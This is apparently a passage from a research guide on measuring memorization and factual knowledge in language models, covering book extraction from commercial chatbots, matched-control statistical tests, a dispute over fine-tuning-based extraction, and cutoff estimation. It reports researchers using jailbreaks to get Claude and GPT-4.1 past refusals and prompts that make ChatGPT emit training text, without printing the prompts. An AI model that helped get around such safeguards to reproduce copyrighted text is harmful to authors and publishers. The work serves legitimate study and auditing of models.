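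ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first appeared to reveal almost none of its training text. Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and produce training text 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, and they estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. OpenAI's training had made the model behave like an assistant but had not removed the memorized text.

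OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. Memorized text that was not in this collection would have looked like ordinary output.

Image generators can also reproduce training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point to a 2023 paper by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, who extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. The images they recovered typically occurred many times in the training data. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture each time. If many random starts lead to almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it.

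The model's size helps explain why duplicated images are the ones at risk of being reproduced. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind Stable Diffusion, described the model as two billion images squeezed into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, far too little to store most of them in recognizable form. The model can reproduce a particular image only if that image takes up much more than an equal share of the space.

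### Extracting books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone could get a whole book out of a commercial chatbot with modern safeguards, which the earlier work had not established. In August and September 2025, they tried 13 books on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, using text-only access. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The open model Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized most of the 13 heavily.

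The procedure had two phases:

1. The researchers gave the model the start of a short opening passage, usually from the first sentence or two of the book, and asked it to continue word for word. The book went on to the second phase if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the rest of that passage.
2. They asked the model to continue, again and again, until it refused, wrote a phrase such as "THE END", returned an error or used up the query budget. They supplied no more text from the book.

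Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

The researchers then had to measure how much of a book the output contained. Comparing whole books for an exact match would be useless, since one changed word would make it fail. Counting every shared phrase would be too generous, because any two novels have short phrases in common. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, keeps only long matches:

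1. **Find matching blocks.** A program finds the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then searches the text before and after it in the same way.
2. **Join close neighbours.** It joins two blocks if at most two words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word. It then drops blocks shorter than 20 words.
3. **Join again, less strictly.** It now allows gaps of up to ten words that differ by no more than three, and drops everything shorter than 100 words.
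4. **Divide.** It adds up the matching words in the remaining blocks, leaving out the words in the gaps, and divides by the number of words in the book.

Suppose the chatbot reproduces 70 words of the *Courier*'s 600-word report, changes one word, and then gets the next 58 right. The program joins these into a block of 128 matching words. If the chatbot then rewrites a six-word phrase in seven words and gets another 40 right, the second round of joining brings the block to 168. A separate run of 60 matching words later in the report is too short to count, so near-verbatim recall is 168/600, or 28%, even though 228 of the report's words appear in matching runs.

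For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows. The cost is for the second phase only.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

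Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. But most of the experiments on the 11 in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed in the first phase with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel from 2012, and for a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

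A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although it wrote its own version of the opening scene with the same characters and much the same events. The score counts only near-verbatim text, so it doesn't measure whether a model knows the story.

### Why the figures are lower bounds and not a ranking

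GPT-4.1's 4.0% mainly reflects its refusal to continue at the end of the first chapter, which left the rest of the book untested. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request but accepted an identical one later.

The other figures are probably also too low. Most came from a single run that began on the first page, and once the output drifted from the original, the model was continuing its own wording. The measure also excludes passages under 100 words and text that appears in the wrong order. Fine-tuning may bring out text that ordinary prompts don't, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used it to extract books.

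The table doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorized more than Gemini or Grok. Ahmed and colleagues chose the response length and other settings separately for each model to recover as much text as they could. They used a jailbreak on only two of the models, and they don't know how one would have affected the other two. Gemini's score on the Harry Potter book changed considerably when they varied two settings that discourage repetition. A fair ranking would need the same procedure for every model, with repeated runs on many more books.

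The experiments are much stronger evidence that extraction is possible than that it is a practical way to pirate books. Each model received only a few words of the Harry Potter book and returned thousands, which shows that it had memorized the text. But at $120 a copy, nobody would pirate a novel this way.

### What open-weight models add

With open weights, researchers can measure the probability of every passage in a book without having to get past refusals or filters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model would reproduce the second half when given the first.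 They also calculated how much of the book lay within passages above a given probability.

Most of the models memorized little or none of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized a few almost completely. This table shows how much of two books was in passages with at least the stated probability.

| Model and book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
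| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had both books in their training data. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over the Llama models. These differences almost disappear in averages. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized essentially all of *1984* but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the whole collection of books. A newspaper therefore learns very little about its own articles from a developer's average extraction rate.

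Cooper and colleagues also generated the entire Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search and fed the model its own output, 50 tokens at a time. Beyond this, they only inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model was about to stop. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

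These percentages are not directly comparable with near-verbatim recall. The window test gives the model 50 tokens of the real book before every passage, so one mistake does not affect the next result. In the commercial experiments, the model had only the opening and its own output. Prompts with more real text can extract much more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An editor who tries only the first sentence of an article could easily miss text that the model would complete if given the first half.

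Memorization by one model also does not show that another has memorized the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size, had memorized 4% and 6%. Researchers can use results from an open model to choose which books to try on a closed one, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but they still have to test the closed model itself.

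The 2025 percentages don't show whether later versions of a commercial model will be easier or harder to extract text from. Larger models tend to memorize more, which could make extraction from newer ones easier, but better filters or less repetition in the training data could make it harder. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by late November 2025, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems tested in December. The second phase cost between $1.37 and $119.97 per model for the Harry Potter book, so repeating it would be cheap by the standards of a court case.

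## Telling memorized text from predictable text

Suppose the editor gives the chatbot all of the bridge report except its last four words, "closed until further notice", and the chatbot supplies them. Anyone could have guessed that ending, so the match is no sign that the model memorized the article. The book extractions from commercial chatbots are convincing because they reproduce thousands of words of a novel, far too many to guess. For shorter matches, an investigator needs some way to tell memorization from good guessing.

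### Matches without memorization

A model can reproduce text without having memorized it. The simplest case is a stock phrase, and another is a prompt that contains the answer. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the others. A researcher who had tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate, although the model was just copying from the prompt.

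Prompts can also leak the answer less obviously. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt was mostly gibberish, but it included three words from the remark, "worst", "possible" and "scenario". Passing the test therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

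### The matched comparison

The remedy in all these cases is to try the same procedure on texts that the model cannot have memorized. Researchers had often done this as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turned it into a statistical test, called a conformal test, with a false positive rate (FPR) that the tester chooses in advance:

1. The tester fixes the model, the prompts, the settings and the score. The score might be the probability that the model gives to the second 50 tokens of a passage after reading the first 50.
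2. The tester collects *N* matched controls, which are known non-members chosen in the same way as the candidate text, with the same source, format and length.
3. The tester scores the candidate and all the controls by the same procedure.
4. The tester computes the p-value, (1 + *c*)/(*N* + 1), where *c* is the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate.
5. If the p-value is no higher than the target FPR, the tester claims that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

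Suppose the editor has 999 control articles and a target FPR of 1%. If nine controls score at least as high as the bridge report, the p-value is 10/1,000, or exactly 1%, and the report passes. If ten do, the p-value is 1.1% and it fails. The report therefore has to score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

This works because a non-member chosen the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 1%, however the scores are distributed. If the prompt leaks the answer, the controls score higher too, and the threshold rises with them.

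With only 50 controls, the editor could never make a claim at the 1% level, because even if the bridge report beat all of them, the p-value would be 1/51, or almost 2%. A 1% test needs at least 99 controls, and with exactly 99 the report would have to beat every one.

The 1% is an average over the possible sets of controls. With 999 controls drawn independently, the threshold's actual FPR would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of draws. The 1% also applies to each article separately, so if the editor tested 1,000 articles that the developer had never used, about ten would pass. To keep the chance of even one false claim across all 1,000 below 5% with the simplest correction, the editor would need 19,999 controls.

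As with extraction, a model may pass because it was trained on a near-copy of the text, such as a reprint on another site, and a failure is not evidence against memorization.

The score doesn't have to be a probability, so the test also works with text-only access. The editor could give the chatbot the first half of each article, ask 20 times for the rest, and record only whether any attempt reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. If that happened for the bridge report and for none of the 999 controls, the p-value would be 0.1%. If it also happened for 15 controls, the p-value would be 1.6%, and the result would not be significant at the 1% level.

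### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which continues text instead of answering questions. The members were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from 2024 entries. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, and it had to produce the next 10 or 50.

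| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified FPR of that test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to claim memorization at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that probability, minus the FPR | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token endings, the same test would flag 1.84% of texts the model had never seen. That is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training texts, so a study without controls would have overstated memorization considerably. The comparison doesn't show which matches were lucky guesses. For 50-token endings, the false positive rate of 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single matching control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

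The last row shows that long endings give more evidence of memorization than short ones, even though the model reproduces far fewer of them, because long endings are so hard to guess. Many unseen 10-token endings are almost certain from the context, so a 10-token ending is evidence of memorization only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95%. Almost no unseen 50-token ending gets a probability above one in 100,000, so even a probability of one in 10,000 is a sign of memorization.

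Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens before they call something extraction. These results support requiring a minimum length, but not 50 tokens in particular. At a length of one token, greedy decoding was right for 65% of members and 58% of controls, and the controls' rate then fell faster than the members' as the endings got longer. A fixed minimum length can substitute for comparing members with controls when no controls are available, but it would fail for a long, highly predictable text, such as a standard legal notice with a new company name.

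### Testing a single book

An author usually wants to know how much of one book a model has memorized. There is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues score every overlapping 50-token passage of the book, which they call a census. They do the same for a book by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. They set the threshold at the later book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten. This threshold doesn't guarantee a false positive rate, because overlapping passages share most of their words and so aren't independent samples.

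The later book often quotes older text, and those quotations have to be removed before the threshold is set. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Leaving those lines in would have raised the threshold and hidden real memorization.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B were as follows. The last column uses a threshold 100,000 times as high.

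| Book | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share above the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A probability as low as 10⁻²⁶ can be evidence of memorization. A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁷ if its tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.29, and 10⁻²¹ if the average is 0.38. Apart from the quotations, no passage of the later novels was that predictable.

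No feasible amount of sampling would reveal most of this memorization. A tester has to feed in the book and read the probability of each token, which the main commercial interfaces no longer allow in a single request. An interface that returns the 20 most likely next tokens would in principle be enough if it continued the text instead of replying to it. The book experiments counted only the 40 most likely tokens at each position and gave a passage a score of zero if it contained any other token. A tester could do the same with 20, as long as the control book was scored the same way.

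### The refined definition of extractable memorization

Because a model can memorize text that nobody could ever get it to write, Cooper and colleagues proposed a definition with two conditions. The tester first fixes an extraction procedure, a query budget *n* and a tolerance δ. A text is extractably memorized if:

- its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison, and
- the procedure produces it within *n* queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, either by sampling or by another method of similar cost.

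With a budget of 100,000 queries and a tolerance of 5%, the second condition requires a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. For *The Da Vinci Code*, this is far stricter than the first condition, which requires only 10⁻²¹, so only 12.3% of the book is extractable word for word. The share rises to 18.7% if a copy may differ by up to five token edits. For 10-token Wikipedia endings, the first condition is stricter. A tester could easily get the model to produce an ending whose probability is 0.5, but claiming memorization requires 0.95.

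The definition doesn't specify a realistic budget, and Cooper and colleagues give 100,000 only as an example. An author worried about piracy might choose a much smaller budget, while someone worried about a leaked phone number might choose a larger one.

### Whether later texts are fair controls

The method's weak point is its assumption that the controls are exchangeable with the candidate, meaning that a candidate the model has never seen should tend to score no higher or lower than the controls. Later texts may not meet this condition, and differences in date have already misled many evaluations of membership inference. For example, the training data of a model trained up to 2023 includes other texts about the people and events in a 2022 Wikipedia entry. The model may therefore predict the wording of that entry better than that of a 2024 entry, even if neither was in its training data.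 The threshold would then be too low, and the true FPR would be higher than the certified one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to report how they chose their controls.

The objection is most serious for short endings. A 10-token ending may be little more than a name and a date, so some of the difference between 7.54% and 1.84% could easily come from familiarity with the subject.

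It has less force for the books, although the large ratios in these results are easy to overinterpret. A passage that exceeds the threshold by a factor of 100,000 has tokens that are only about 26% more probable on average, because the difference compounds over 50 tokens. A modest difference in style could produce that. The result is convincing because the threshold comes from the most predictable passage in an entire later novel, and more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeds it by that factor. Familiarity with the plot seems unlikely to explain this.

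Only one passage from the thriller *Killer Instinct* (2006) beat its control, a book from 2025, so a gap of 19 years doesn't by itself make a book look memorized. But this is only one book, and models' training data probably contains much less about it than about *The Hunger Games*.

Some texts have no good match. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to compare an existing one with other mysteries or general English prose. The tester could then claim only that the model predicts the story better than that kind of text.

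Contaminated controls cause the opposite error, an underestimate of memorization. Of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained text from before the cutoff, and removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contamination is also at issue in a broader dispute over whether extraction is reliable evidence. In 2025 Ken Liu and colleagues, and separately John Morris and colleagues, argued that it is not, because models can complete text word for word without having been trained on it. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near-copies of training text from the texts they treated as unseen, so the completions may have been memorized.

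### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A dispute about fine-tuned commercial models shows how much the minimum length and the controls can matter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes experiments with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. The researchers split the books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt in about half as many words. They fine-tuned the models to turn such summaries back into the original text, then gave them summaries of excerpts from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

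The fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from the real books, in one case more than 460 consecutive words. They did so even when they were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on books by other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the books during their original training and that fine-tuning made the text accessible again.

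The paper's best-known finding is that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. This figure, called bmc@5, is the share of the book's words that fall within a match of at least five consecutive words in any of the outputs. The researchers remove any five-word phrase that also appears in the prompt.

Cooper (2026) calls this measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the criticized paper in copyright cases. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but makes three main criticisms of the coverage figures.

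First, five words are too few to rule out a coincidence. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and the outputs contain about 100 times as much text as the book, so there are many opportunities for chance matches. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

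Cooper's second criticism is that the summaries leak the answer. Suppose a summary of the *Courier*'s report mentions that "inspectors examining the bridge found that 14 of its bolts had cracked". A model that had never seen the report could easily write "inspectors found 14 cracked bolts". Those five words match the article, and the filter leaves them in because they aren't consecutive in the prompt.

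The third is the lack of negative controls. The researchers did not run the same process on any books published after the models were trained, so nobody knows what coverage an unseen book would get. They did fine-tune GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real novels, and its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that the researchers described this result as "near-zero extraction", although the same coverage in the main experiments would have counted as memorization of almost a fifth of the book.

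An apparent later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes analyses that bear on all three points. One breaks down coverage by match length. For models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, coverage averaged 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. These figures suggest that, for a typical book, the coverage does come from short generic matches, although the paper presents them as evidence that it does not.

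For a few books, however, the claim of extensive memorization holds up under a much stricter standard, which counts only matches of more than 50 words. Such matches in GPT-4o's outputs cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. These are the figures to cite, since no summary could supply that much exact wording. But they combine pieces from many separate outputs, and nobody could put the pieces in order without a copy of the book.

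Another analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers scored books against outputs the models had written for unrelated books, and coverage averaged 11.1%. That is well below the averages in the main experiments, but nearly a third of the 35.2% average for models fine-tuned and tested on the same author. The 11.1% figure also excludes any effect of summaries that leak a book's text, because the summaries behind these outputs described a different book.

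The researchers tested for leakage by checking whether summaries that shared more words with their excerpts led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't explain the long matches, though Cooper never claimed it did. The analysis used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it provides little evidence about matches of five to nine words.

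The missing control would be fairly easy to run. The 81 books include *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code*, whose authors published *Sunrise on the Reaping* and *The Secret of Secrets* in 2025, after GPT-4o's training. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost about $11,500, so testing one more book would cost about $140.

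## Measuring which facts a model holds

Whether a model knows a fact or has a skill can matter regardless of where it learned it. For example, a person may want to know whether a chatbot will give out their home address, and a safety team may want to know whether a model can explain how to culture a pathogen. The obvious test is to ask, but a single answer is weak evidence because the model may guess correctly or happen to get something wrong that it usually gets right. A tester can learn much more by asking repeatedly and in several forms, unless the model is deliberately withholding what it knows, which calls for other methods.

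### Testing a single fact

Calderon and colleagues started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages and looked for details that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text and that wouldn't change over time. They used a language model to help write ten questions and tasks about each detail, and dropped the detail if a web search suggested more than one possible answer to any of them. They put each question to each model eight times. In the multiple-choice versions, they placed the correct answer in each position twice. Testing a leading model this way cost about $500.

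For a single fact, a tester with text-only access can proceed as follows:

1. Write several questions with one short answer that nobody could work out, some asking about the fact in reverse.
2. Ask each question many times, with web search off and a new conversation for each attempt.
3. Offer the correct answer among plausible wrong ones, in shuffled order, and count how often the model picks it. If the interface returns log probabilities, score the candidate answers with those instead.
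4. Repeat all this with control questions whose answers the model cannot know.

A model may know a fact even when its first answer is wrong. Suppose the *Courier*'s editor asks the chatbot how many cracked bolts inspectors found in the Tarn Street bridge, and it answers 12 when the correct number is 14. In 100 further attempts, it answers 12 in 35 cases, 14 in 30, and other numbers in the rest. The editor then asks the same question about ten bridges that closed after the model's training ended. The chatbot again answers 12 about a third of the time but 14 only 4% of the time, so the 30 correct answers for Tarn Street are probably more than guesses. When the editor offers the options 9, 12, 14 and 17, the chatbot picks 14 in 17 of 20 attempts for Tarn Street and in about 5 of 20 for the other bridges.

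The comparison with the other bridges is essential because a model may have a fixed preference for a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues' method of identifying models depends on such repeatable errors. An uninformed preference has roughly a one in four chance of being correct on a four-option question, however often the editor repeats it. The chance of picking 14 at least 17 times in 20 would be about one in 30 million only if each attempt were a separate blind guess. Asking about other details is more informative, because if the chatbot also prefers the correct date, the correct inspector and two other correct details, the chance of getting all five right by luck is about one in a thousand.

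One correct answer among many samples is not enough to show that a model knows a fact. If the correct number of bolts is 14, a model that guesses evenly between 1 and 50 has an 87% chance of giving that answer at least once in 100 attempts.

The tester can correct for guessing over a set of questions. If the model answers a share *a* correctly, and would get a share *c* right without the knowledge, it knows about (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers. With four options and blind guessing, *c* is 0.25, so a score of 70% means that the model knows about 60% of the answers. If it can usually rule out some of the wrong options, *c* might be 0.4, and the same score means that it knows about 50%. Control questions are the best way to estimate *c*.

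The direction of a question can matter more than its wording. Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between two phrasings and found no significant differences, although averages can hide individual facts whose recall depends on wording. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for most of the models, so these models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

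*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting two figures when results vary with a question's wording. The first is the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording, which is an approximate upper limit on what it knows. The second is the share it answers correctly in every wording, which is what a user can rely on. The same two figures work for skills such as solving maths problems.

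A tester also has to check each detail separately, because a model may know about something without knowing much about it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested about 200 models on facts of varying obscurity. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models correctly answered 73% of questions about names and 47% of questions about founding or opening years. Li's explanation is that a famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, while few of those texts give the year it opened.

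### Telling recall from inference

A capable model can sometimes work out a fact it never learned. For example, if it has learned that the council closed every bridge on the river in March, it can infer that the Tarn Street bridge closed in March. Whether a model learned or inferred a fact matters to someone who wants to know what it learned in training, or whether a developer has removed a fact. It may not matter to a deployer who only cares what information the model can give people.

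The most reliable approach is to ask about arbitrary facts. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by following a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. For questions about computer scientists, Li also required a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person, because a model might guess the research field. A tester can check questions about events by giving them to an older model whose training ended before those events. Any question it answers correctly was guessable.

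Another approach is to switch off the model's written reasoning, as Calderon and colleagues did to test whether models encoded a fact. The drawback is that reasoning also helps with plain recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to match the original length. The model could not infer anything from that text, but its accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra tokens seem to give the model more computation before it answers.

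Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model wrote down related facts. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off, they recovered most of the improvement. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning did not benefit more than simple ones, although only about 100 questions had those labels. Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning helps models recall facts, since it recovered a much smaller share of the facts that models did not encode (5–20%) than of those they did.

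For simple facts, then, switching reasoning off excludes a little inference but misses a good deal of real knowledge. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra, so a tester has to rely on questions whose answers can't be guessed. Asking explicitly for careful thought may also help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that such models don't recall as much as they could by default.

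### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's knowledge a tester misses by looking only at outputs. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher, and compared two kinds of score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external one.

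The researchers asked their three open models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and used three kinds of score:

- the probability that the model would generate the answer, with or without an adjustment for length
- the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks the model whether the answer is correct
- the output of a simple classifier, which they trained on the model's activations for about 2,000 other questions

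One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the version adjusted for length.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
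| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Asking this question once would probably produce "BMW". Asking it 100 times gives a 70% chance of seeing "Volvo" at least once, but "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 attempts. When asked to judge the answers, the model ranks "Volvo Buses" joint first with a wrong answer. Only the classifier ranks every pair correctly.

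Across the three models, the classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best external method. For example, if output probabilities put half the pairs in the right order, a classifier with that advantage would order 70% correctly. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so a tester cannot apply one correction to every model.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the classifier ranked it first for some of these questions, which made up 9% of all questions. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only those where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

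These cases show recognition rather than recall, because someone had to supply the answer first. That limits the practical concern, since a user with no idea of the answer could not get it by asking this question again. A user with a shortlist of possible answers might still be able to exploit such knowledge.

For text-only tests, the results support asking the model to judge candidate answers as well as produce them. The probability of "True" was the best external score in every setting, and a tester can estimate it by repeating the question and counting how often the model answers "True". The results also mean that a count of facts found through text is a lower bound, provided the tester has corrected for guessing. The size of the shortfall is unknown for commercial models, because training the classifier requires access to the model's activations. It may be smaller for stronger models.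 *Thinking to Recall* found that weaker models gained more from reasoning and took this as a sign that they had more hidden knowledge.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Asking about dated events can show roughly when a model's knowledge stops. Developers often publish a cutoff date, and a chatbot will usually give one when asked, but the two can differ by years. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured the cutoff in *LLMLagBench* with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. One question was who had been shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, put the scores in date order, and used an algorithm to find where the average dropped.

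For Grok-4, the score dropped in late 2024, which fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model's own answer was November 2023. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the score dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's answer was September 2021. A model's own statement about its cutoff is therefore almost useless as evidence. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) likewise measures whether a model claims to know a fact separately from whether it answers correctly.

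Some models had two drops. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before Anthropic's stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may reflect separate stages of training. But Kimi K2, Mistral Medium 3 and Gemma 3 27B, from three other developers, had drops within about a week of that one, which suggests that the questions became harder then or that something changed in the web text all the developers use. Refusals also make the drops harder to interpret, because a model may decline questions about a period that its training data covers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about the period before February 2023, 47% of those about the period between the two drops, and 95% of those about the period after the second.

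A benchmark that keeps the same mix of questions every month avoids part of this problem. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 four-option questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They first test whether a model's accuracy declines, with at most a 5% chance of detecting a decline that isn't there. Then they fit a curve that starts flat, falls in a straight line and flattens again at a lower level. For example, if accuracy is about 60% up to January and falls steadily to 30% by May, the model's knowledge starts to decline after January and reaches its boundary in May.

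They also fit separate curves for four topics (economic policy, industry sectors, market movements and individual assets), since a model's knowledge of interest-rate decisions might extend several months later than its knowledge of share prices. The topic curves are less precise. Chance alone can easily shift a month's accuracy by about 7 percentage points with the 50 questions on one topic, compared with 3 or 4 points with all 200.

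Measured cutoff dates tend to be earlier than the true end of the training data. One reason, according to *Dated Data* (2024), is that web collections contain old versions of pages such as Wikipedia articles alongside the latest ones. Another is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains few texts about the last months before the cutoff. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and an earlier date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, and *HindsightBench* (2026) measured cutoffs before even that earlier date.

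The measured date is therefore a poor guide for choosing control texts in a test of membership or memorization. If the *Courier*'s editor measures a cutoff of May, articles from June may still be in the training data. Articles published after the model's release are safer controls, as long as the developer has not updated the model since.

### Estimating a model's size from rare facts

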